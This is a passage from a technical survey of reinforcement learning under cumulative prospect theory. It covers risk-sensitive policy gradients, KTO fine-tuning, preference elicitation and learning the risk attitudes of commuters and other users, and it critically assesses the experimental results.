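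To estimate the gradient to within ε with high probability, both n and m must be of order 1/ε², ignoring logarithms. The number of parameters enters only through a logarithm, whereas the number of runs CPT-SPSA needs grows with it. Reaching a policy whose gradient has length at most ε takes on the order of 1/ε² iterations, or 1/ε⁴ runs in total, so halving ε requires 16 times as many runs. The gradient estimate is still biased, but the algorithm never divides this bias by a shrinking δ, so the batches can grow at any rate. As with CPT-SPSA, the guarantee covers only stationary points.

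The sample bounds also require the slope of w to be Lipschitz, so it can't change abruptly. The steep ends of Tversky and Kahneman's function and Prelec's violate this condition. Lepel and Barakat's remedy is to cut a share c off each end of the function and stretch the rest:

w_c(p) = [w(c + (1 − 2c)p) − w(c)] / [w(1 − c) − w(c)].

Cutting off the ends of the curve can change the decision. A cut of 0.1% at each end lowers the 1992 weight on a 5% chance of a loss from 11.1% to 10.6%, and a cut of 2% lowers it to 8.5%. The commuter prefers A only if the weight exceeds 9.2%, so the larger cut makes the algorithm recommend B. The smaller cut stays closer to the 1992 weights, but it leaves a sharper curve and raises the bound on n about 2,000-fold.

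Both methods estimate the distribution afresh in every iteration. *Stochastic Approximation Methods for Distortion Risk Measure Optimization* (Jiang, Heidergott and colleagues, 2025) instead updates running estimates of its quantiles. For example, the estimate of the 90th percentile rises by 0.9 of a step after a higher outcome and otherwise falls by 0.1 of a step, so it settles where 10% of outcomes are higher. The policy changes more slowly so that the quantile estimates can keep up. The agent can then use small batches without a lasting bias. After k iterations, the convergence rate is k^(−2/3) for smooth distortion functions, and k^(−4/7) for a version that also handles jumps. The method covers distortion risk measures but not CPT's separate treatment of gains and losses.

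### Value-based learning for nested scores

For a nested objective, an agent can store a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state and improve it step by step, as in Q-learning. Ramasubramanian and colleagues developed two such algorithms, CPT-SARSA and CPT-Actor-Critic. Both try an action repeatedly from the same state and add the immediate cost of each trial to the discounted value of the next state. They sort and weight these totals to produce a CPT estimate, then move Q(s, a) towards it. CPT-Actor-Critic also keeps a table of preferences that sets the probability of each action.

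Trying an action repeatedly from the same state requires a simulator that can return to that state, which a real commuter can't do. Training then continues from the best next state found, so the agent practises in better conditions than it will meet later.

In theory, each update multiplies the difference between any two sets of estimates by at most the discount factor. For a given policy, the estimates therefore converge to a single answer, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. This guarantee is stronger than convergence to some stationary point, but it applies to the nested score. The experiments also use the 1992 weights, which the proof excludes.

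Borkar and Chandak (2021), in *Prospect-theoretic Q-learning*, distort the value of the future with an S-shaped function u and leave probabilities unchanged. Apart from some added noise, the update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + step · [ r + γ · u(Q(s′, a′)) − Q(s, a) ].

They proved that the estimates converge to an equilibrium, but there may be several. In *Prospect Theoretic Q-Learning*, a set of slides on the same project, Chandak (2020) explains that the equilibrium is unique if the slope of u stays below 1/γ.

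Suppose a problem has one state, one action, a reward of 2 at every step, γ = 0.9 and u(x) = 20/(1 + e^(10 − x)). The equation Q = 2 + 0.9 · u(Q) has solutions near 2, 9.7 and 20. An agent whose estimate starts below 9.7 will end near 2, and one that starts higher will end near 20, although both receive the same rewards. In Chandak's simulations with 2 to 100 states, a steep u usually led to one of two equilibria, depending on the starting values. A purpose-built system of four states had four stable equilibria.

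### The traffic-signal experiment

Prashanth and colleagues tested CPT-SPSA on a simulated road network. They compared it with two other versions of SPSA, one that minimised average delay and one that used CPT's value function without probability weighting. The overall score averaged the paths' CPT values, weighted by each path's share of road users.

Each algorithm trained for 200 iterations, with two simulations of 500 steps per iteration. The simulation length stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't seem to have used the growing batch sizes that the proof requires. The researchers then fixed each policy and ran 100 test simulations of 1,000 steps. CPT-SPSA had the highest CPT values, followed by the version without probability weighting and then the version based on averages. The paper shows these results only as histograms.

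Traffic lights with fixed timings scored −46.14, even though their own delays served as the reference point. The score is presumably negative because their delays vary around that point and losses count for more than gains.

The ranking confirms that adding each part of the CPT formula to the algorithm improved its score on that formula. The study didn't ask travellers for their preferences, so the ranking doesn't show that they would prefer the new lights. The results also omit average delays, so a city couldn't tell how much extra delay, if any, the CPT policy causes.

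### Bandits with gains and losses

Lepel and Barakat ran a simpler test with two bandits. In the gain bandit, a safe arm pays 2 and a risky arm pays 5 or nothing with equal chances. The loss bandit reverses the signs. They compared their algorithm with an ordinary policy gradient and one that maximises a risk-averse exponential utility:

| Algorithm | Gain bandit | Loss bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | risky | safe |
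| Exponential utility | safe | safe |
| CPT policy gradient | safe | risky |

Only the CPT agent chose the safe arm for gains and the risky arm for losses, which is the reflection effect found in experiments with people. Lepel and Barakat conclude that expected utility can't reproduce both choices. This is true of the two alternatives they tested, but too strong as a general claim. Their value function has an exponent of 0.6, which gives the sure 2 a value of 1.52 and the gamble 1.31 without any probability weighting. The preference reverses when the outcomes are losses, so expected utility with this S-shaped function makes the same two choices as the CPT agent.

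The switch also depends on the parameters. With the 1992 medians, the CPT agent would choose the safe arm in both bandits, though only narrowly in the loss bandit, where the sure loss scores −4.14 and the gamble −4.21. The experiment shows that the algorithm can find the choices its parameters imply, but it does not show that standard estimates of human preferences imply a switch.

An agent that maximises ordinary expected reward can also switch between caution and risk. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) studies problems in which entering a catastrophic state ends the run. The best policy has a safe zone and a region where it takes desperate gambles, and the value of a state follows an S-shaped curve with apparent loss aversion. Ordinary Q-learning reproduced the pattern over 500,000 episodes. Such a switch therefore doesn't show that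 an agent has a CPT objective.

### Grids and trading

To test how the algorithms scale, Lepel and Barakat compared their policy gradient method with CPT-SPSA on grids of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 9 × 9 squares, with ten runs for each size. Their method scaled better, as the theory predicts. But even the largest grid has only 81 squares, so the results are little evidence of how the methods would perform on problems the size of a city's road network.

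They also trained trading agents on Bitcoin prices with different value functions. Agents with lower reference points got higher CPT scores, but they didn't necessarily trade better. With a lower reference point, some losses count as gains, which raises the score even if the trades stay the same.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues used grids with obstacles. The agent paid 1 for each ordinary square and 10, 20, 30 or 40 for each visit to one of four obstacles. It moved in the intended direction 90% of the time. Over 100 test runs, the average numbers of visits were:

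| Cost of the obstacle | Q-learning | CPT-SARSA | CPT-Actor-Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.82 | 0.01 | 1.87 |
| 20 | 2.81 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 30 | 4.55 | 0.03 | 1.42 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper attributes the difference to the CPT objective, which it describes as closer to human behaviour. Another possible explanation is that Q-learning hadn't finished learning. With a discount factor of 0.9, wandering forever on ordinary squares has a total discounted cost of 10, the same as one immediate visit to the lowest-cost obstacle. An agent that minimises expected cost should therefore avoid all four obstacles, but Q-learning made 30 visits per run, which suggests that its training was incomplete. The CPT agents also had lower total costs in most runs.

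The test couldn't show loss aversion either, because every outcome was a positive cost and the value function treated gains and losses alike. The comparison with human behaviour is also untested, because no people navigated the grids.

### Deep networks

CPT-SPSA is hard to use on large neural networks because its gradient estimates get noisier as the number of parameters grows. Markowitz, Chau and Wang (2021), in *Deep CPT-RL*, reduced the problem by training in two stages. They first trained a whole network to maximise average reward with PPO, a standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithm. They then froze all layers but the last, reset that layer's roughly 17,000 parameters and retrained it with SPSA to maximise a CPT score. For comparison, they repeated the second stage with two other objectives, average reward and CVaR over the worst 25% of runs.

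The agent was a simulated robot that had to cross a crowd of pedestrians who couldn't see it. It earned up to 1 point for progress and lost 0.02 for each time step. A collision ended the run. The reference point depended on how far the robot got, so that a quick collision wouldn't count as a gain just because it saved time. Each agent completed 5,000 test runs with 10 pedestrians, the number used in training, and another 5,000 with 11 to 15:

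| Objective | Pedestrians | Mean reward | 1st percentile of reward | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 0.418 | −0.172 | 29.4% |
| CPT | 10 | 0.432 | −0.085 | 34.3% |
| CVaR | 10 | 0.262 | −0.029 | 2.8% |
| Average | 11–15 | 0.358 | −0.066 | 18.8% |
| CPT | 11–15 | 0.375 | −0.123 | 24.0% |
| CVaR | 11–15 | 0.239 | −0.020 | 1.8% |

These measures are more informative than a CPT score, because anyone can check whether a robot reached its goal. The CPT robot moved more slowly and got further before colliding. But it had a higher mean reward than the robot trained to maximise mean reward, so training hadn't found the best policy for the second robot's objective. The CPT score may have been easier to optimise in this case. In the larger crowds, the CPT robot's worst runs were worse than the other robot's, which weakens the paper's claim that the differences between the robots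 carried over to harder tests.

Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, trained whole networks with a policy gradient. Their algorithm sorts each batch of runs, usually 30, by total reward and weights each run by its rank. Lepel and Barakat point out that this objective distorts the distribution of raw returns, whereas the standard CPT objective distorts the distributions of subjective gains and losses.

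The experiments used simulated robots that had to avoid hazards. In the three environments where the main text compares objectives, a pessimistic weighting earned more reward at lower cost than CPT's human-like weighting, the plain average or an optimistic weighting. The pessimistic weighting gives the worst 5% of runs about 12.6% of the weight and the best 5% only 1.6%, whereas CPT raises the weight of both extremes. The researchers suggest that giving bad runs more weight makes the agent explore more and correct its weaknesses. If so, training on a distorted objective can be useful even when the designer cares only about average performance.

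*Modeling Human Behavior Without Humans* extends deep CPT learning to several interacting agents. It applies CPT's values and weights when updating both the policy and the value estimates. The designer sets the parameters that determine the agents' attitudes to risk, rather than estimating them from data on people.

### KTO and language models

The most prominent use of prospect theory in machine learning is probably Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method for fine-tuning language models. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced it in *Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* (2024). KTO learns from individual responses labelled good or bad, whereas direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, learns from pairs of responses in which a person has chosen the better one.

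For a response y to a prompt x, KTO defines a reward

r = log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ),

where π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is a fixed copy from before training. The reward is positive if training has made the response more likely. The reference point z₀ is an estimate of the average reward over the model's own responses. The value of an example is then

λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀)) for a good response,

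λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r)) for a bad response,

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, β controls its steepness, and λ_D and λ_U set the importance of good and bad examples. Training maximises the average value. Because σ flattens at both ends, an example has little further influence once its reward is far from the reference point.

As Lepel and Barakat note, KTO leaves out probability distortion. Its objective is therefore an ordinary average over examples, so training doesn't require sorting returns or increasing the batch size. The omission also makes KTO a much weaker test of CPT than one would expect from its name. Users also never see the probability ratio that serves as the reward, and they label single responses rather than choosing between gambles. By default, λ_D and λ_U are equal, so KTO doesn't include the usual loss aversion either.

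Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO matched or outperformed DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. But *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reported that KTO scored below DPO in all four training set-ups on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the responses. KTO's clearer advantage is that it can learn directly from thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, while DPO needs comparisons between two responses to the same prompt.

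## Finding out what a person prefers under risk

The algorithms in the previous section started with a score whose values, weights and reference point a designer had already chosen. An agent acting for a particular commuter has to learn these from her. She can't write them down, so the agent has to infer them from her answers to questions, her descriptions of herself and the choices it observes her make.

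### Several explanations for one choice

Under CPT, a choice depends on how bad the commuter finds each delay, which delay she treats as normal, and how much weight she gives to each probability. Different combinations of these can produce the same choice. Suppose a driver always takes route A when it would make him 10 minutes late and route B has a 5% chance of making him an hour late. He may do so because he regards 10 minutes late as normal, like the neighbour in the earlier example, or because he expects to be punctual and gives the 5% chance a weight of more than 21%.

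Values and weights are just as easy to confuse. Suppose a commuter tells an app which certain delay would be exactly as bad as each of three gambles. Two quite different descriptions of her predict these answers:

| | Description 1 | Description 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a delay of d minutes | d^0.88 | d^1.2 |
| Weight on a 5% chance | 11.1% | 5.0% |
| Weight on a 50% chance | 45.4% | 34.1% |
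| As bad as a 5% chance of an hour | 5.0 minutes | 5.0 minutes |
| As bad as a 50% chance of an hour | 24.5 minutes | 24.5 minutes |
| As bad as an even chance of 30 or 60 minutes | 43.3 minutes | 40.7 minutes |

Description 1 uses the 1992 medians, so she overweights the rare jam. In description 2, she weights the jam by its true probability but finds long delays disproportionately bad. Description 2 comes from raising the penalty and the weight in description 1 to the same power, about 1.36. This doesn't change the ranking of gambles with a single possible delay, so no number of questions about such gambles can tell the descriptions apart. A question about a gamble between two different delays can, but her answers under the two descriptions would differ by less than 3 minutes, a difference that a rough answer could easily hide.

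A researcher can avoid the problem by assuming a formula for the weights. Tversky and Kahneman's formula rules out description 2, because it can't leave 5% unchanged while lowering 50% to 34%. The conclusion then depends on the formula as much as on the person's answers.

### Why recorded outcomes reveal nothing about probability weighting

Many systems learn preferences by showing a person two recorded runs and asking which was better. They usually interpret the answers with the Bradley–Terry model:

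P(X preferred to Y) = σ(β · [V(X) − V(Y)]), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

V is the person's score for an option, and β measures how consistently she answers. With β = 1 and the 1992 medians, route A scores −7.6 and route B −9.2, so she picks A with probability of about 83%. The learner fits the parameter values that make her full set of answers most probable. It can't separate β from the scale of V, because doubling every score and halving β leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. If every outcome is a loss, the loss-aversion factor λ only rescales V, so the learner can't separate λ from β either.

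Now suppose the app asks about two past trips, one 4 minutes late and the other 60 minutes late. Both delays have already happened, so each has a probability of 1, which every weighting function leaves unchanged. The function w therefore drops out of the formula, leaving only the difference in value between the two delays.

Two drivers might share the 1992 value function, but one uses the 1992 weights and the other doesn't distort probabilities. The first prefers route A and the second prefers route B. Yet for every pair of recorded trips, both drivers give each possible answer with the same probability, so no number of these comparisons could distinguish them. To find the difference, the app has to ask about lotteries or policies, such as the two routes themselves.

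This argument assumes that people judge a recorded trip only by its outcome. Someone might instead dislike a punctual trip because it could easily have gone wrong. Her judgment would reveal something about her attitude to risk, but in a Bradley–Terry model of outcomes it would wrongly count as a dislike of punctual trips.

In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) proved a related result for yes-or-no decisions. Their example is a doctor who decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating a healthy patient and 1 − c the loss from missing a heart attack. A doctor who minimises expected loss treats whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If tests always settle the diagnosis, she treats only patients who are having a heart attack, whatever c is, so an observer cannot infer c from her decisions.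 An observer who sees many doubtful cases can find the probability at which she starts to treat. Locating c to within ε takes on the order of 1/(p·ε) decisions, where p measures how often cases fall near the threshold.

A person's choices under uncertainty depend on both how she trades off the two errors and how she weights probabilities, so the choices alone don't separate the two. A doctor who starts treating when the chance of a heart attack reaches 5% appears to consider a missed heart attack 19 times as bad as needless treatment. If she distorts probabilities according to the 1992 medians, the same threshold implies a ratio of only 7.6. The proof avoids this ambiguity by assuming that she doesn't distort probabilities.

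### Lottery questionnaires

A common questionnaire is the price list that the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury published in 2002. Each of its ten rows offers a safe lottery that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. In both lotteries, the chance of the higher prize is 10% in the first row and rises by 10 percentage points per row. Someone who always picks the lottery with the higher average payout switches to the risky one in the fifth row, and a more cautious person switches later. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reports that 56% to 81% of Holt and Laury's participants were risk averse, depending on the experimental condition.

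The switching row shows how cautious a person is, but not why. A person who values money as x^0.7 and doesn't distort probabilities switches in the sixth row, and so does a person who values every dollar equally but uses the 1992 weights for gains. An agent that treated these two people alike would choose wrongly for at least one of them in other situations, such as a gamble on a very unlikely prize.

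People also answer differently when nothing is at stake. Holt and Laury found more risk aversion when they actually paid out the winnings, and higher stakes made people more cautious only when the money was real. An app that sets its parameters from answers about imaginary gambles may therefore take more risk than its users would.

Researchers could correct a consistent bias of this kind, but differences between methods in who appears more cautious are harder to deal with. Clatterbuck and colleagues quote a 2014 review in which Holt and Laury found that the order of participants, from most to least risk averse, changed with the method of measurement. The review also found little correlation between a person's attitudes in different tasks, and little evidence that any task explained how willing people said they were to take everyday risks. Answers can also depend on the size of the stakes,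 the wording and whether the procedure lets people do calculations.

Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore advise against training agents on hypothetical lotteries. If developers use them anyway, the questions should be coarse and resemble the decisions that the agent will make. One of their examples is a choice between two flights. The flight with a long layover has a 40% chance of taking 14 hours and otherwise takes 16. The flight with a short layover has a 40% chance of taking 8 hours and otherwise takes 20. Both take 15.2 hours on average, so the traveller's choice depends on how she feels about the variation in travel time. This question seems much easier to answer than one about abstract prizes, although choosing the long layover could still reflect either a dislike of very long journeys or a fear of unlucky ones.

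### Self-reports and past behaviour

Asking people how willing they are to take risks works better than one might expect. The economist Thomas Dohmen and his co-authors asked about 22,000 Germans to rate their willingness on a scale from 0 to 10. According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, the answers gave a fairly reliable estimate of people's overall tendencies. Reports about smoking, traffic offences and playing sports also predicted how much risk people took in experiments with real payoffs.

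Dohmen's team asked people separately about taking risks in areas such as driving, health and money. The correlations between areas were about 0.5, and a single underlying factor explained about 60% of the variation. The second figure adds little to the first, because five or six answers that all correlate at 0.5 produce a common factor of about that size. A correlation of 0.5 means that caution about money accounts for only a quarter of the variation in caution on the road. Part of this overlap may come from how people use a 0-to-10 scale, since some prefer the middle and others the ends.

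*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* proposes starting with this question and assigning each user to one of five classes. For an international flight, an agent for the most cautious class would get its user to the airport six hours early, and an agent for the boldest class one hour early. The agent would then adjust to the user's choices in each area separately. This is a sensible starting point for a new user, but a number from 0 to 10 doesn't include a reference point or show whether the user fears rare disasters or generally dislikes delay. Somebody must also decide which action suits each class.

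Self-reports about particular events are less reliable than general self-reports. People forget the options they turned down, remember unusual trips better than ordinary ones, and may want to seem sensible.

Direct observation avoids these problems and records the same kind of decision the agent will make. Clatterbuck and colleagues consider actual behaviour more valid than hypothetical choices for this reason. Laidlaw and Russell add that watching people decide avoids the gap between described and experienced risks. But a log of trips doesn't show which alternatives a driver considered. If she never takes route B, she may be avoiding the jam, or she may not know the road exists.

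A log doesn't show how likely she thought a jam was either. A driver who has never been caught in the jam may take B because she thinks it is always clear. An observer who knows that the true chance of a jam is 5% would wrongly infer that she hardly minds an hour's delay. The app could ask her how often she expects a jam, which most people can answer, and use her answer alongside the log.

### Learning values and risk attitudes together

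The Bradley–Terry model can also use comparisons of uncertain options if V is a CPT value. The learner then estimates the values of outcomes and the CPT parameters from the same answers. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps a robot that moves among pedestrians. The robot had seven possible actions, such as slowing down or turning left. For each action in each scene, the researchers simulated 50 outcomes and recorded five features, including progress, distance from pedestrians and collisions.

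Three types of simulated user compared pairs of actions. One maximised expected utility, one followed CPT with the 1992 medians, and one followed CPT with stronger loss aversion and probability weighting. For each type, the researchers trained one learner that assumed expected utility and another that estimated the CPT parameters along with the values of the five features. They measured regret in new scenes as the user's true score for the best action minus the true score for the action the learner chose.

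| Simulated user | Learner with lower regret | Effect of more comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Expected utility | The extra CPT parameters make learning less efficient |
| CPT, 1992 medians | CPT | Its regret falls steadily; the other learner's stays higher |
| CPT, stronger distortions | CPT | Its regret falls steadily; the other learner's stays higher |

The paper plots the regrets, averaged over five random seeds, without printing their values.

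The expected-utility learner goes wrong because it can account for caution only through the values it assigns to outcomes. Suppose it learns that the commuter considers a 5% chance of an hour's delay as bad as a sure delay of 5 minutes. It infers that an hour's delay is 20 times as bad as 5 minutes. If it treats sure delays as bad in proportion to their length, it then predicts that a 50% chance of the hour is as bad as a sure delay of 50 minutes. With the 1992 medians, she would consider it only as bad as a sure delay of about 24 minutes. The learner matches her choice about the rare jam by overestimating how much she dislikes jams, so it will be far too cautious when jams are common.

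The CPT learner had an advantage because it fitted the same formula that generated the answers. The experiment therefore shows how much a wrong model worsens the robot's choices, but not which model fits real people. Tung and colleagues leave tests with people to future work. The experiment also measured how good the robot's choices were, not how accurately the learner estimated the CPT parameters. A learner with the wrong mixture of values and weights could choose well in these scenes and then fail in scenes with very different probabilities.

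Inverse reinforcement learning uses a person's behaviour, rather than their answers to questions, to find the rewards that would make their observed sequence of actions most likely. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (Tian, Sun and Tomizuka, 2020) adapts this method to people who follow cumulative prospect theory. In the paper's simulation, two people leave a room through different doors without colliding. Because neither knows what the other will do, their movements provide some information about how they weight probabilities.

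The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Given the current guess about rewards and weights, calculate the CPT value of every action in every situation, using a nested objective.
2. Calculate how likely each observed move was, assuming that people choose better actions exponentially more often.
3. Change the rewards and the weighting parameter slightly in the direction that makes the observed moves more likely.

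It also infers how many steps of reasoning about the other person ("I think that she thinks") each person performs. In 100 simulated pairs of paths, it identified this number correctly for 86% of one person's paths and 92% of the other's. The correlation between learned and true rewards averaged 0.879, compared with 0.538 for a standard method that assumes neither CPT nor limited reasoning. Probability weighting may account for only part of the improvement, because the standard method also leaves out limited reasoning and treats the other person's path as known in advance.

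The reference point was fixed at zero and all rewards were positive, so the algorithm had no losses to learn from. It estimated the weighting parameter but not the curvature of the value function. This is easier than learning the preferences of a real commuter, whose values, weights and reference point are all unknown.

### Methods that take the attitude to risk as given

Some methods called risk-aware learn only what a person values and leave her attitude to risk to the designer. Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024), in *RA-PbRL*, developed an algorithm of this kind for preference-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent never sees a reward and only learns which of two runs a person prefers. Each round has four steps:

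1. Estimate from past runs how actions change the state, and from past answers how much the person values each feature of a run.
2. Keep every model of the environment, and every set of values, that fits the data well enough.
3. Discard policies that these models and values rule out as the best.
4. From the remaining policies, run the two whose scores could differ most, and ask the person which of the resulting runs was better.

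The score can be static or nested, and can be CVaR or another weighted average of quantiles. For both static and nested scores, total regret over K rounds grows roughly like √K. For static CVaR, the bound is proportional to 1/α, where α is the tail share. For nested scores, the bound also contains a factor of 1/√p, where p is the lowest probability with which any policy visits a state it can reach. This factor is about 4.5 when p is 5% and about 32 when p is 0.1%. Zhao and colleagues proved that this dependence on p is unavoidable in some problems.

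The experiments used a four-state MDP and a simulated running robot, with α, the tail share, set between 5% and 40% in the MDP. The designer supplied α each time. The algorithm couldn't have learned it, because the person compares completed runs and her answers would be the same whatever tail share she cared about. So the method suits a hospital or a car maker that has already decided how cautious a system must be, but an app meant to copy a user's own caution would have to get α some other way.

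Wrong answers about the worst runs do more damage under CVaR than under an average, because CVaR gives those runs extra weight. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, consider an adversary who reverses up to C of a person's K answers. In their set-up, the person compares each new run with the same reference run. Their algorithm gives less weight to an answer if it concerns features about which the agent still knows little, since a false answer would shift the estimates most there. When it knows the environment's probabilities, its regret is at most of the order

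(d/κ) · √(K/α) + d · C/(κα),

ignoring logarithms and smaller terms. Here d is the number of features and κ is the lowest slope of the curve that converts a difference in value into the probability of an answer. Going from the plain average (α = 1) to the worst 10% multiplies the main term by about 3.2 and the corruption term by 10.

With α = 20% and 20 false answers in 6,000 rounds, the algorithm's total regret averaged about 2,600 to 2,700 under four kinds of attack. A version that allowed for corruption but weighted all answers equally averaged about 5,370 to 5,500. When the agent also had to learn the environment's probabilities, the algorithm's regret was about 3,560 to 3,630, and the equal-weight version's was about 5,940 to 6,030. A method that ignores corruption can have lower regret over a run of this length because it explores less, but its estimates of its own uncertainty become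 unreliable. With known probabilities and 80 false answers, in every trial, the range it computed for the person's values excluded the true values.

This protection covers reversed answers. Random inconsistency is a different problem, which the Bradley–Terry model already allows for. If someone answers honestly but her preferences follow a different model, her answers aren't corrupted, and discounting a few of them won't correct the model.

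Risk measures can also be used in DPO, an alternative to KTO that learns from pairs of responses. DPO applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the same log-ratio that KTO uses as its reward, and normally minimises the average error over all pairs. A risk-aware version puts extra weight on the pairs, prompts or groups of annotators with the largest errors. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea mainly for IPO, a related method, and extends it to DPO.

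Their main version applies the risk measure to the alternatives a response competes against. Suppose people prefer one response to each alternative 60% of the time. They always prefer a second response to three of the five alternatives, and never to the other two. Both responses win 60% of the time on average, but against the worst 40% of alternatives, the first still wins 60% of the time and the second never wins. In experiments, Horwitz and colleagues found that training with such measures improved safety without a statistically significant drop in how often responses were preferred. The risk here is that a response does badly for some prompts or people, or against some alternatives. The designer chooses how much that matters, so training doesn't reveal whether a user would accept a 5% chance of missing her flight.

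### Choosing the questions

A person will answer only a limited number of questions, so the agent's choice of questions matters. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, calculate in advance how often to ask each available question. They assume that a score is a weighted sum of d known features, and choose the mixture of questions that minimizes the worst prediction error. This never requires more than d(d + 1)/2 different questions, or 55 for ten features, however many are available.

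Their example shows why choosing questions at random can be wasteful. If only one of L questions gives information about a certain feature, an agent that chooses at random asks it on average once in L times. The bound on its squared error after n answers is then proportional to dL/n, compared with d²/n for the best design. With three features and 1,000 questions, the first bound is about 330 times the second.

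The commuter's three gambles have the same structure. Her answers about a single possible delay leave one combination of values and weights undetermined, and only the gamble between 30 and 60 minutes helps to determine it. A designer would learn less from hundreds of questions about single delays than from a short survey that included this gamble. Mukherjee and colleagues' method doesn't apply directly, because it models average rewards, whereas CPT multiplies unknown values by unknown weights. A designer would have to approximate the model around an initial guess, perhaps from a self-report, and update the questions as answers came in.

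Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer gives the most information about the difference between two options' scores when the person is equally likely to choose either one. But Clatterbuck and colleagues note that people have significant difficulty distinguishing options that are close in quality. If these comparisons make people tired or careless, they may produce the worst data despite being the most informative in theory.

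### Training people to answer as the model assumes

A designer can try to make people's answers fit a preference model, rather than fitting the model to people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gets 50 for reaching its goal. People compared short stretches of play. One model assumes they favour the stretch that collected more points. Another assumes they favour the stretch whose moves came closest to the best possible play. The two models can predict different choices, for example when a vehicle picks up coins while driving away from the goal.

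In three interventions, the researchers displayed the relevant number next to each stretch, taught people to calculate and use it, or changed only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?", and the alternatives asked which path had better immediate outcomes or reflected better decision-making.

| Intervention | People | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 50 to 65 per group | Closer to either model |
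| Training | 10 per group | Closer to either model |
| Changing the question | 9 per group | Slightly closer to the points model; no significant change for the best-play model |

Answers that fit the model better didn't always lead to better learning. People trained on the points model followed it closely, but the rewards the algorithm learned from their answers produced comparatively poor play. Training people on the best-play model did improve the learned rewards. In the 2026 version of the paper, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that in one case, people who had learned a model in one task no longer followed it in a new task, possibly because the procedure was too tiring.

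Neither version studies attitudes to risk, although both suggest that the approach might extend to them. A natural extension would display the average delay next to each route or teach people to calculate it. The commuter might then choose B, and her answers would fit an expected-utility learner very well. But the designer wanted to know whether she would accept a 5% chance of an hour's delay, and the display or training would have changed her answer.

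Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that their interventions change how people express preferences without changing the underlying rewards. That is plausible in the delivery game, where the researchers taught everyone the point values and could check the results against them. Probability weighting has no such independent standard, because it is part of how a person gets from values to a choice. The training corrects a mistake if overweighting a rare jam is one, but if it is a preference, the training removes what the agent was supposed to learn. The answers would agree with the model equally well in both cases, so good agreement can't show which has happened.

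No interface avoids the problem entirely. The 2026 version cites studies in which annotators changed their answers because they believed they were shaping a learning system, and it recommends treating human feedback as a survey measurement rather than a reading of stable preferences. As a precaution, a designer could ask some questions in two formats and keep a group of users who receive no training. If the estimated attitude to risk changes with the format, the designer at least knows how much the interface affected it.

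### Language-model agents

Recent tests of agents built on language models have mostly measured the models' own attitudes to risk. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) starts with plain gambles over dollars and tokens, then adds decisions from different areas. It reports how cautious each model is overall, whether its caution changes between areas, and how sharply it switches from a safe option to a risky one. A user who wants a cautious agent could use these results to choose one, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether that agent decides as the user would.

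*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) takes a language model's utilities directly from its internal scores for the options, instead of estimating them from thousands of noisy answers. This works because a language model that answers with a single token follows the same formula as a standard economic model of choice, of which Bradley–Terry is the two-option case. Every language model tested was risk averse. The study also trained an open model to have two chosen levels of risk aversion, and its method accurately recovered both from choices that the model hadn't seen in training.

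So a model can be given a specified attitude to risk, at least when it answers immediately. The study doesn't establish whether the attitude persists when the model reasons first. Its estimates also rely on a quadratic utility function, which can't represent a user who fears rare jams but gambles when a long delay is likely.

*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) comes closer to testing a match with people. It asks language models to answer as survey respondents, estimates a coefficient of risk aversion from the models' choices, and compares it with estimates from the real participants. For data from Nanjing and Hong Kong, it also examines whether the language of the survey changes the simulated preferences. A commuter's agent would need a stricter test that compares its predictions with each person's choices, using decisions the agent hadn't seen. The test should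 also ask each person the same questions twice, because people's answers vary between sessions and an agent can't be expected to predict someone's choices more accurately than that person repeats them.

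## Combining the preferences of several people

Traffic lights and shared vehicles affect many people at once. Even if everyone's attitude to delay is known, the agent needs a way to choose when people disagree. The simplest rule is to add up their scores. Prashanth and colleagues did this in the traffic-signal experiment, weighting each path's CPT value by its share of road users.

All drivers in the simulation had the same value and weighting functions. The rule therefore assumes that one unit of CPT value matters equally whoever receives it, and this assumption is easy to miss until people have different scores. Suppose that the commuter shares a car with a colleague who cares only about average delay:

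| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague (average delay) | −4 | −3 |
| Commuter (CPT value) | −7.6 | −9.2 |
| Sum | −11.6 | −12.2 |
| Sum with the commuter's scores halved | −7.8 | −7.6 |

A has the higher total score, but if the commuter's scores are halved, B does. She would make the same choices either way, so we can't tell from them which scale is right.

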